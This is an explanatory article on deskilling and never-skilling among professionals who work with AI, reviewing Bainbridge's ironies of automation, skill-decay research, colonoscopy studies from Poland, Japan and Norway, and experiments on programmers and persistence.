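# Deskilling and the retention of unaided human expertise in AI-assisted work

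## What deskilling is and what unaided skill is kept for

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It can happen when people hand a task to artificial intelligence (AI) and so practise it less. A doctor who always reads scans with software that marks the suspicious areas may, after some years, find less on an unmarked scan than before. Psychologists and engineers were already writing about this worry around 1980, in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. It has returned because AI now does much of the work that people in some professions used to learn by doing. A hospital, bank or software company that adopts AI has to decide how much work its staff should still do without it, and which staff should do it.

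For a radiologist who screens mammograms for breast cancer, unaided performance is how well the radiologist screens without AI help, measured perhaps by the share of cancers they find. Assisted performance is how well the radiologist and the AI system screen together. The delegation level is the share of a task, or of a stream of decisions, that people hand to the machine. If software clears 60 percent of scans as normal and no doctor looks at those, the delegation level is 60 percent.

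People's performance with AI can rise while their unaided performance falls. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), describes people who work at a high level because they are "borrowing skills from the AI". A test taken with AI cannot separate borrowed skills from the person's own, a point that Gan and Gan (2026) make about performance measurement in general in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Finding out whether someone has lost a skill therefore requires testing them without AI.

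Scientific American reports that a group of accountants lost an automated (non-AI) accounting system they had relied on for more than a decade, and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a plain case of deskilling. The best-known possible case involving AI is a study of Polish colonoscopy specialists. After their clinics introduced AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls that evidence contested.

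Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. A trainee radiologist who has only seen scans marked by software may never learn to search an unmarked one. Natali, Marconi and colleagues call much the same thing "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*. The distinction between never-skilling and deskilling affects both the remedies and the evidence needed. Researchers can measure deskilling as a fall from a person's own earlier results, but a never-skilled person has none, so researchers must compare them with people who learned without AI. In a trial that made this comparison, software engineers who had worked with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards than those who had worked without one.

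Medical writers often add mis-skilling, in which a person learns a faulty skill by adopting the machine's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with introducing the three words together, and adds that a clinician's expertise is uneven. A doctor with thirty years' experience may have a weak grasp of one rare presentation, and so can lose one skill while failing to acquire another.

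Skill loss is also different from two other problems in work with machines. A fully competent reviewer may defer to the software and accept a wrong answer (automation bias), and a fully competent operator may not have been following events when the alarm goes off. More practice at the task would not necessarily fix either problem.

### Two meanings of the word

In an older sense that many writers still use, "deskilling" means reducing the skill a job requires. In 1974 Harry Braverman, an American writer on labour, published an account of how employers break skilled work into standardised tasks that need less expertise. Matt Beane, a management researcher, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that for factory workers, particular roles and the knowledge attached to them disappeared, there were fewer openings, and pay was usually lower. AI can do the same to office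 work if it lets people with little training produce what once took an expert.

The other meaning of deskilling is a person's loss of ability through disuse, whether or not the job changes. Authors readily switch between the two meanings. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines deskilling in one sentence as a reduction in the skill a task requires and in the next as the erosion of clinicians' own reasoning. Natali and colleagues treat the personal loss as consistent with Braverman's notion of deskilling.

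The two kinds of deskilling often occur together, since a doctor whose job shrinks to approving the machine's suggestions also gets less practice at diagnosis. But either can occur alone. A company can redesign a job to require less skill and fill it with new recruits, who haven't lost any skill themselves. A hospital can keep the same job title, entry requirements and salary while its specialists slowly get worse at working without AI. Job descriptions and wages show the first change, but detecting the second requires testing people. From here on, deskilling means the loss of a person's own ability.

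### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement of the problem. It is mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge began with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to remove them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

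Taking over a process requires manual and cognitive skill, and Bainbridge argued that automation weakens both. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The judgement of how much to adjust, and when, deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own poor correction.

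Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators need more skill than average when they take over, because something is wrong and unusual actions are necessary, but automation has removed the ordinary work that would have given them that skill.

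Bainbridge also argued that the former manual operators who monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s were using skills they had gained before automation, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. She added that operators intervene less often when the automatic system is better, and so learn less on the job. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

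The paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few laboratory and industrial studies, and it does not estimate how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. Later writers also tend to omit the limits of its conclusion. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, no human can respond in time, so the designer must provide a reliable automatic response or not build the plant. The case for keeping a skilled operator is strongest for processes that must be kept running, such as the flight of an aircraft, and that leave the operator time to act.

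Much of the argument applies to AI with little change. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a future in which AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, do most routine work and people handle only complicated exceptions and serious failures. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, model the last irony with an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of errors. In their example, staff with a very good automated checker catch 99.3 percent of errors while it works but 21.5 percent when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. With a less informative checker, staff catch 75 percent when it first fails. These numbers come from assumed values, not a real workplace, but they show that a sensible manager who foresees the loss of skill may still choose it.

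### Four reasons to keep people who can work alone

Bainbridge was concerned with operators who monitor automated systems and take over from them. Organisations that use AI have four distinct reasons to keep unaided skill: to provide a baseline for measurement, to serve as a fallback, to judge what the machine produces, and to train successors. Retained unaided practice is work that an organisation deliberately has people do without AI for any of these reasons.

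An organisation first needs an unaided baseline, which is the measured results of people working without AI. Without one to compare against the results of people working with AI, a manager cannot know whether the AI is helping. The comparison is needed because a person and an AI together do not always do better than either alone. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which human–AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two, especially where the AI was better than the person. Results from before the AI was introduced become outdated as the cases and the staff change.

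A fallback consists of people who can take over when the machine fails, is withdrawn or meets a case it cannot handle. Maintaining it takes resources every day, but it is needed only occasionally. *Managing the Human Fallback* treats it as an investment in which a company keeps a worker involved in production when the AI alone would do better, giving up output now to have a more skilled worker later. In some industries the law requires workers to stay in practice. Gan and Gan summarise United States rules under which a licensed nuclear reactor operator keeps active status only by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming.

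People also need skill to judge machine output during normal operation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of people who are "able to delegate, but not accurately judge the outcome". The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

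Unaided work also trains the next generation of experts. In medicine, Natali and colleagues write, students and junior doctors become experts by taking on harder and harder cases under supervision. The narrow, repetitive tasks they start with are the ones an organisation is most likely to give to AI first. A firm can do this for years without noticing any harm, because its senior staff learned their skills before the change, much like the operators of 1983.

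These purposes can require different people and very different amounts of practice. In a hypothetical hospital reading unit, twelve radiologists use AI on both screening mammograms and emergency head scans.

To set a baseline for reading mammograms without AI, a screening unit needs a large random sample of ordinary scans, read by the ordinary range of its doctors. If six scans in a thousand show a cancer, finding one more or one fewer in a thousand readings shifts the detection rate by about 17 percentage points. Ten thousand readings, or over 800 for each of twelve doctors, would contain about sixty cancers. Even then, if the doctors find around 80 percent of them, chance alone will typically move the result by five points in either direction.

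The number of doctors needed as a fallback depends on how urgent the scans are and how long the software is unavailable. Screening mammograms can wait a few days while a supplier repairs the software, so a short failure requires hardly any fallback. Head scans of patients with a suspected stroke cannot wait an hour, so the unit needs at least one doctor on every shift who has recently read such scans quickly and without the software, which might mean half a dozen people on a rota. If a regulator withdrew the software for a year, nearly every doctor in the unit would need to be able to read scans without it, including mammograms.

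Every doctor who signs a report that AI helped produce is responsible for judging the AI's output. These doctors need experience with cases the software gets wrong. A random set of mostly normal scans contains few of those, so a modest set of chosen cases would probably teach them more. Trainees need the most practice. They need to read large numbers of scans over several years, with corrections from a teacher who can still read scans unaided.

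The same hour of practice may serve two purposes, but the unit cannot assume that it does. If it used its trainees' unaided readings as the baseline, for instance, it would be comparing the AI-assisted system with beginners and would overrate the software. Some skills serve none of the four purposes. Satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their own way, and most drivers have little reason to practise it. Where nobody needs a skill to measure, take over, judge or teach a task, its loss may be worth accepting.

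### How much people delegated in late 2026

Software companies that build AI have gone furthest in handing work to it. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review that work and write less of it themselves. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes, nor does it make clear how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

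The share is also a poor guide to how much practice remains. Anthropic reported that the daily volume of code per engineer had grown to more than 45 times its 2024 average. If contributions are counted by volume, the tenth written by humans could still be about four times what an engineer contributed in 2024. It could also be close to nothing. Checking whether engineers are still practising would require a count of the code they write themselves, which the published percentage does not provide.

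Delegation is uneven even inside these companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. These success rates indicate how much work researchers could delegate more than how much they do delegate.

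AI use is widespread in medicine, but it is harder to establish how heavily clinicians rely on it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,007 American clinicians in a West Health–Gallup survey had used AI for work in the past year, while only 20 percent had received any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 53 percent had used it to review test results or images, but that figure doesn't distinguish those who did so once from those who no longer look at a result without it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88 percent of doctors were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and the concern was more pronounced among those with less than ten years in practice.

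## How experienced workers lose a skill they stop using

Psychologists call the loss of an unused skill "skill decay" and have measured it since the early twentieth century. In a typical experiment, they train people to a set standard, test them, leave them without practice for days or months, and test them again. Tasks are scored differently, so researchers express the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an average performer who loses one standard deviation ends up below about 84 percent of the group's original scores.

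### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles and found an average skill loss of nearly one standard deviation. The loss was close to zero on the day of training, about 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.3 after more than a year. The loss doesn't increase steadily because the results for each interval come from different experiments on different tasks, and only three results cover more than a year. The results are good evidence that people lose unused skills, but they don't reliably show how quickly.

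*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) drew on a much larger set of 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covered only procedural skills, meaning learned actions that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about thirteen.

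An earlier version of the analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), estimated that someone of average accuracy at the end of training would drop to about the 16th percentile after nine to twelve months without practice. Nearly half of the intervals without practice in that analysis were a week or shorter, so there is much less evidence for the estimates at a year. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

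Some skills fade faster than others. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks (those involving perception, problem solving and decisions) and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell about three times as much as speed (1.00 against 0.32). Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also links greater mental demands to greater loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a similar pattern among pilots, who largely keep their manual skills under automation but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The reviews differ on whether people forget fixed sequences, such as a pre-flight check, faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target.

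These results may not mean that radiologists and endoscopists (doctors who examine the body's interior with a camera) are at particular risk, even though searching an image for signs of disease is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy. Most of the people in these experiments had only just learned the task. In the 1998 review, 88 percent of the results came from laboratories, and perceptual skills were not a main concern. Tatel found that people kept complex, real-world skills better than simple laboratory ones, and that occasional chances to perform a task slowed the loss of accuracy.

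Experts have also kept practising long after they first became competent, which psychologists call overlearning. Older reviews ranked overlearning among the strongest protections against skill decay. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included any information about overlearning. Published decay rates therefore probably overstate what a specialist with twenty years' experience would lose in a few months, particularly one who still does part of the work without AI.

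Lost skill usually comes back faster than people first acquired it. Tatel writes that performance after a break is poor at first and then improves rapidly, which is why a fair test of retention should count only the first attempt. Averaging several attempts includes some of the recovery, so the loss looks smaller. But in research Tatel cites on soldiers who operated tank guns and missile launchers, simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what they had forgotten. Neither meta-analysis estimated how many sessions a full recovery takes.

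### Lost ability and lower effort

Unaided performance can fall because someone has lost a skill or because they are making less effort. Suppose an endoscopist finds fewer growths on days without AI. The doctor may no longer recognise a growth when looking straight at it, or may still be able to recognise it but search less thoroughly, out of a habit of waiting for the software to point things out. The detection rate alone cannot distinguish these causes, because both can lower it by the same amount.

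Reduced effort and lost ability should differ in how they start and end. Effort can drop within days and return as soon as the doctor has a reason to concentrate, such as learning that the software has been permanently removed. Lost ability should take longer to develop, and restoring it takes practice. The difference matters to a hospital that wants its doctors to take over when the software fails. A warning that the software is down may be enough for doctors who have only relaxed, but those who have lost ability need retraining first.

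*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which performance dropped sharply without any loss of ability. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, in two sessions separated by a break. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71 percent alone and 39 percent with the AI. The readers could hardly have lost the ability to see those cancers and regained it between sessions. The study was small, the share of AI errors was unusually high, and the drop it measured was in assisted performance. Still, it shows that a change in how people search can cut detection by more than 30 percentage points.

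A detection rate alone cannot show whether doctors have lost a skill or are making less effort. Researchers could record how long doctors spend searching and where they look, or compare their ordinary unaided work with their performance on a test they know counts. They could also withdraw the AI and track results case by case. If doctors return to normal within the first few cases, lower effort is the more likely cause, while gradual improvement over dozens of cases would suggest relearning. Comparing averages several months apart cannot distinguish the two, because doctors may have regained even a lost skill by then.

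### Poland: a fall after three months

The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the large bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the camera picture during the procedure and marks anything that looks like a growth.

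*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

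Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. An odds ratio below 1 means the doctors were less likely to find an adenoma after the software arrived.

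Disuse is a weak explanation for a fall this large in three months. The doctors were still working without AI in the second period, when 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies counted were unaided. The accountants who forgot routine tasks, by contrast, had relied on their software for over a decade. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), doubted that a clinician with over 27 years' experience could lose skill so quickly. He suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

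Budzyń and colleagues similarly proposed that people who rely on decision software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That describes lower effort better than lost ability. In support, they cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when detection software was on, but the experiment did not test how doctors search on days without it.

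In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested a third possibility, skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. The Polish data cannot show whether that happened, because the researchers had no record of how the doctors divided their attention or how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

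### The objections to the Polish result

The most serious objection is that the mix of patients changed. The share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 percent, the share of patients sedated rose from 77.1 to 81.9 percent, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Zhou (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the statistical adjustment had probably not removed all the effects of such differences.

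Budzyń and colleagues had answered part of this objection in their paper. They wrote that the higher share of men and greater use of sedation should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas than women and sedation typically raises detection. The point about men is sound, but their own data don't support the point about sedation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.1 percent of patients without sedation and 25.9 percent of those with it. The small fall in age would have lowered the rate, although the adjustment accounted for whether a patient was over 60.

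A bigger gap is that the researchers did not know why 35 percent of the earlier patients and 40 percent of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy. This matters because, in the Norwegian study described below, the odds of finding a growth were more than twice as high in patients under surveillance for previous polyps or cancer as in patients with symptoms. A change in the mix of reasons among the Polish patients whose reasons were unknown could account for some of the fall, and no adjustment could correct for it.

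Such a shift had a plausible cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled. Osmani suggested that doctors with a heavier schedule may have been more tired or more rushed. But the suspension also removed other work, so their total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies did.

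A change in patients or working conditions should also have affected the colonoscopies done with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 28.4 percent of those they did without AI in the first. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits with adenomas having become rarer or harder to find in all patients.

Critics also note that doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths that are most likely to become cancer. They found 0.062 per colonoscopy before the software arrived and 0.063 after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this steady rate as hard to reconcile with real skill loss. That goes too far, because a doctor who searches a little less well would miss small growths first. Advanced adenomas were also so rare that the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of almost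 half. Still, the result makes it less clear that the missed growths would have harmed patients.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men, and the men's drop was small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months is usually followed by a more ordinary three months, whatever happens in between.

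Two other doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov, suspected that the study had understated the problem. They wrote in the same exchange of letters that AI does little to help doctors find serrated lesions, another type of precancerous growth, and that the Polish team had left most of these out of its count. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and wrote that better trials must determine "whether this effect is genuine".

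### Japan: no decline over three years

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed detection software in half its examination rooms, and the doctors worked both with and without it. From nearly 19,000 patients, the researchers paired 2,356 who had an AI-assisted colonoscopy with 2,356 similar patients who had an unaided one.

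The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each examination depending on whether the doctor does better or worse than a set rate. A change in its slope shows that performance is improving or declining. Unaided detection did not decline in either group during the study. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the software arrived, and showed no significant change among those who had started below 25 percent.

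This period is much longer than the three months in the Polish study, so a real loss has more time to appear, but doctors also have more time to improve for other reasons. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) raised this problem with the Japanese study in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. If doctors were gaining skill from experience or better equipment while losing some through reliance on AI, their rate could hold steady or rise. Pairing assisted patients with similar unaided ones does not solve this, because the patients of 2023 may still differ from those of 2021.

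There is also reason to doubt how well the pairing worked. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more invasive cancers without the software than with it, and suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues (2026), in their *Reply to Henry and East*, reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, with an average size of about 20 millimetres. Because a doctor is unlikely to miss a cancer that size with or without software, they attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it implies that the two groups were less alike than the pairing was meant to make them.

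### Norway: before, during and after

Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in advance and had every doctor work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Thirteen doctors at three clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori was an author of both this study and the Polish one.

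The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more. Among the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the less experienced, it was 31.9 percent before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's final share differed significantly from its first. Between the first and last periods, the share fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three.

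The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors came largely from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of them had low detection rates from the start, and together they did 299 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 in the last. The combined rate for the other four barely changed, from 37.5 to 38.8 percent. The main statistical model, which adjusts for differences between doctors, gave an odds ratio of 1.03 between the first and last phases.

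"No significant change" does not rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Their starting rate was 28.3 percent, so the interval extends from a fall to about 23 percent to a rise to about 31 percent. That fall would be a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the six-point loss in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the interval is 0.79 to 1.34, which corresponds to anything between a fall to 27 percent and a rise to 39 percent.

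The study was small enough that it could easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points. The researchers planned enough colonoscopies for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 percent, and later enlarged the study to raise that chance to 87 percent. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors performed only 476 of the planned 688 colonoscopies.

Changes in patient mix also complicate the comparison between the first and last phases, because the odds ratios adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors saw older patients, and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors find fewer polyps. Both changes would raise detection and could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors saw fewer patients under surveillance for earlier growths, which would lower detection, so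 their small drop may have nothing to do with skill.

### Why the three studies differ

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | One centre, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after its introduction | 2,356 | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
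| Time of the later unaided work | AI-off days in the first three months or so | Throughout three years of mixed use | Months after the last use of AI |
| Measure | Adenomas of any size | Adenomas of any size, tracked over time | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between Norway and Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. In Norway, doctors no longer had the AI, and the experienced doctors' final unaided colonoscopies came about four months after their assisted ones on average. Any loss may therefore have been temporary. A temporary loss could reflect lower effort, which should recover once doctors know that no software will help them, or a small loss of ability that they made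 up through practice. Pedersen and colleagues did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so they cannot say whether unaided performance fell at all.

Timing does not explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also moved between assisted and unaided work, for far longer, and did not decline. The amount of exposure also does not suggest a loss that builds up with use. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, while the Polish doctors each did roughly 40 to 60. The Polish range depends on how many of the first hundred colonoscopies at each centre, which the researchers left out, involved AI.

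The choice of measure may matter more. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, as the steady rate of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian count, which started at 5 millimetres, could have missed the same effect. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Some disliked its sound alerts, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such doctors may be reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who never came to depend on the software would be less affected by losing it.

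The results also contradict each other less than their headlines do. The Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89) and the one for experienced doctors in Norway (0.76 to 1.12) overlap, and both include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower detection by about four percentage points. This comparison is rough because the studies used different measures. Together, they are compatible with a modest, perhaps temporary drop while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, but also with no effect of AI. They offer little support for a large and lasting loss after a few months of use.

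Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. To separate lost ability from lower effort, researchers would also need to test doctors' unaided work during the period of AI use and again immediately after it ends, and to record how doctors search.

### Experts in other fields

There is little evidence about experts outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of AI and clinical reasoning, including any that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. Sánchez found direct evidence in only one, the Polish study. Other studies may well exist, because Sánchez alone chose the sources, did not aim for completeness, and did not include the Japanese and Norwegian work.

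Radiology has strong evidence on AI, but whether radiologists lose skill by using it remains an open question. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. But the trial compared assisted performance with ordinary practice, so it cannot show whether the radiologists who used AI have lost any skill.

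## Skills that are never learned when AI does the practice

The endoscopists in Poland, Japan and Norway could all find adenomas before they started using the software. People who train with AI may never acquire the skill they are practicing, a problem called never-skilling.

A person can finish a task without learning from it. A programmer working without AI tries something, sees it fail, reads the error message and tries again. Each attempt makes them recall what they know, and the errors expose gaps in their knowledge that the feedback helps them fill. If an AI system writes a working program straight away, the programmer finishes the task without any of this. In Scientific American, Kevin Crowston calls this a "disconnect between performance and learning".

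*The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that people build expertise through "productive struggle". But a beginner who spends an hour looking for a misplaced bracket learns little about designing programs, and AI that finds the bracket could leave more time for learning. Whether AI helps or hinders learning therefore depends on which difficulties it removes.

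### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

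The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research was done. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program.

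The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the task, including errors in the Trio concepts that the quiz covered, and had fixed them on their own. Shen and Tamkin believe these programmers learned by doing this. The gap was smallest for reading code, which both groups had done. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

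Experienced engineers can also fail to learn a new skill if AI does the work that would have taught it. Of these 52 people, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The average score was higher without AI at every level of experience.

The way people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six patterns:

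| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
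| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. However, the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts. The table suggests that people can learn while using an assistant, but it doesn't show that telling them to ask for explanations would raise their scores.

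Everyone took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial cannot show what they would have known a month later. The assistant was also an older chat model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, because people using a chat assistant must at least think about what to ask.

In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer who asks staff to practise without AI may need to do more than announce a rule.

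### Giving up sooner

People who stop trying sooner also get less practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults that tested whether a short period of AI help makes people stop trying sooner. The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, including the test.

In the first experiment, everyone received 15 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for answers to the first 12, then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up.

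The first experiment made the gap look larger by excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a threshold the assistant could help weak participants pass. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 percent solved), and the difference in skipping (10 against 7 percent) was no longer statistically significant.

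In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly, compared with 89 percent for the others. The AI users also skipped more questions, 8 percent compared with 1 percent.

These results probably reflect both lower effort and weaker ability. Skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because people had practised less or were less careful. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen AI solve a problem in seconds, working without it feels slower and harder.

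These adults had mostly learned fractions long before, so the experiments did not directly test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. The researchers also did not test anyone the next day. The effect may disappear within an hour, or it may build up in someone who uses AI daily.

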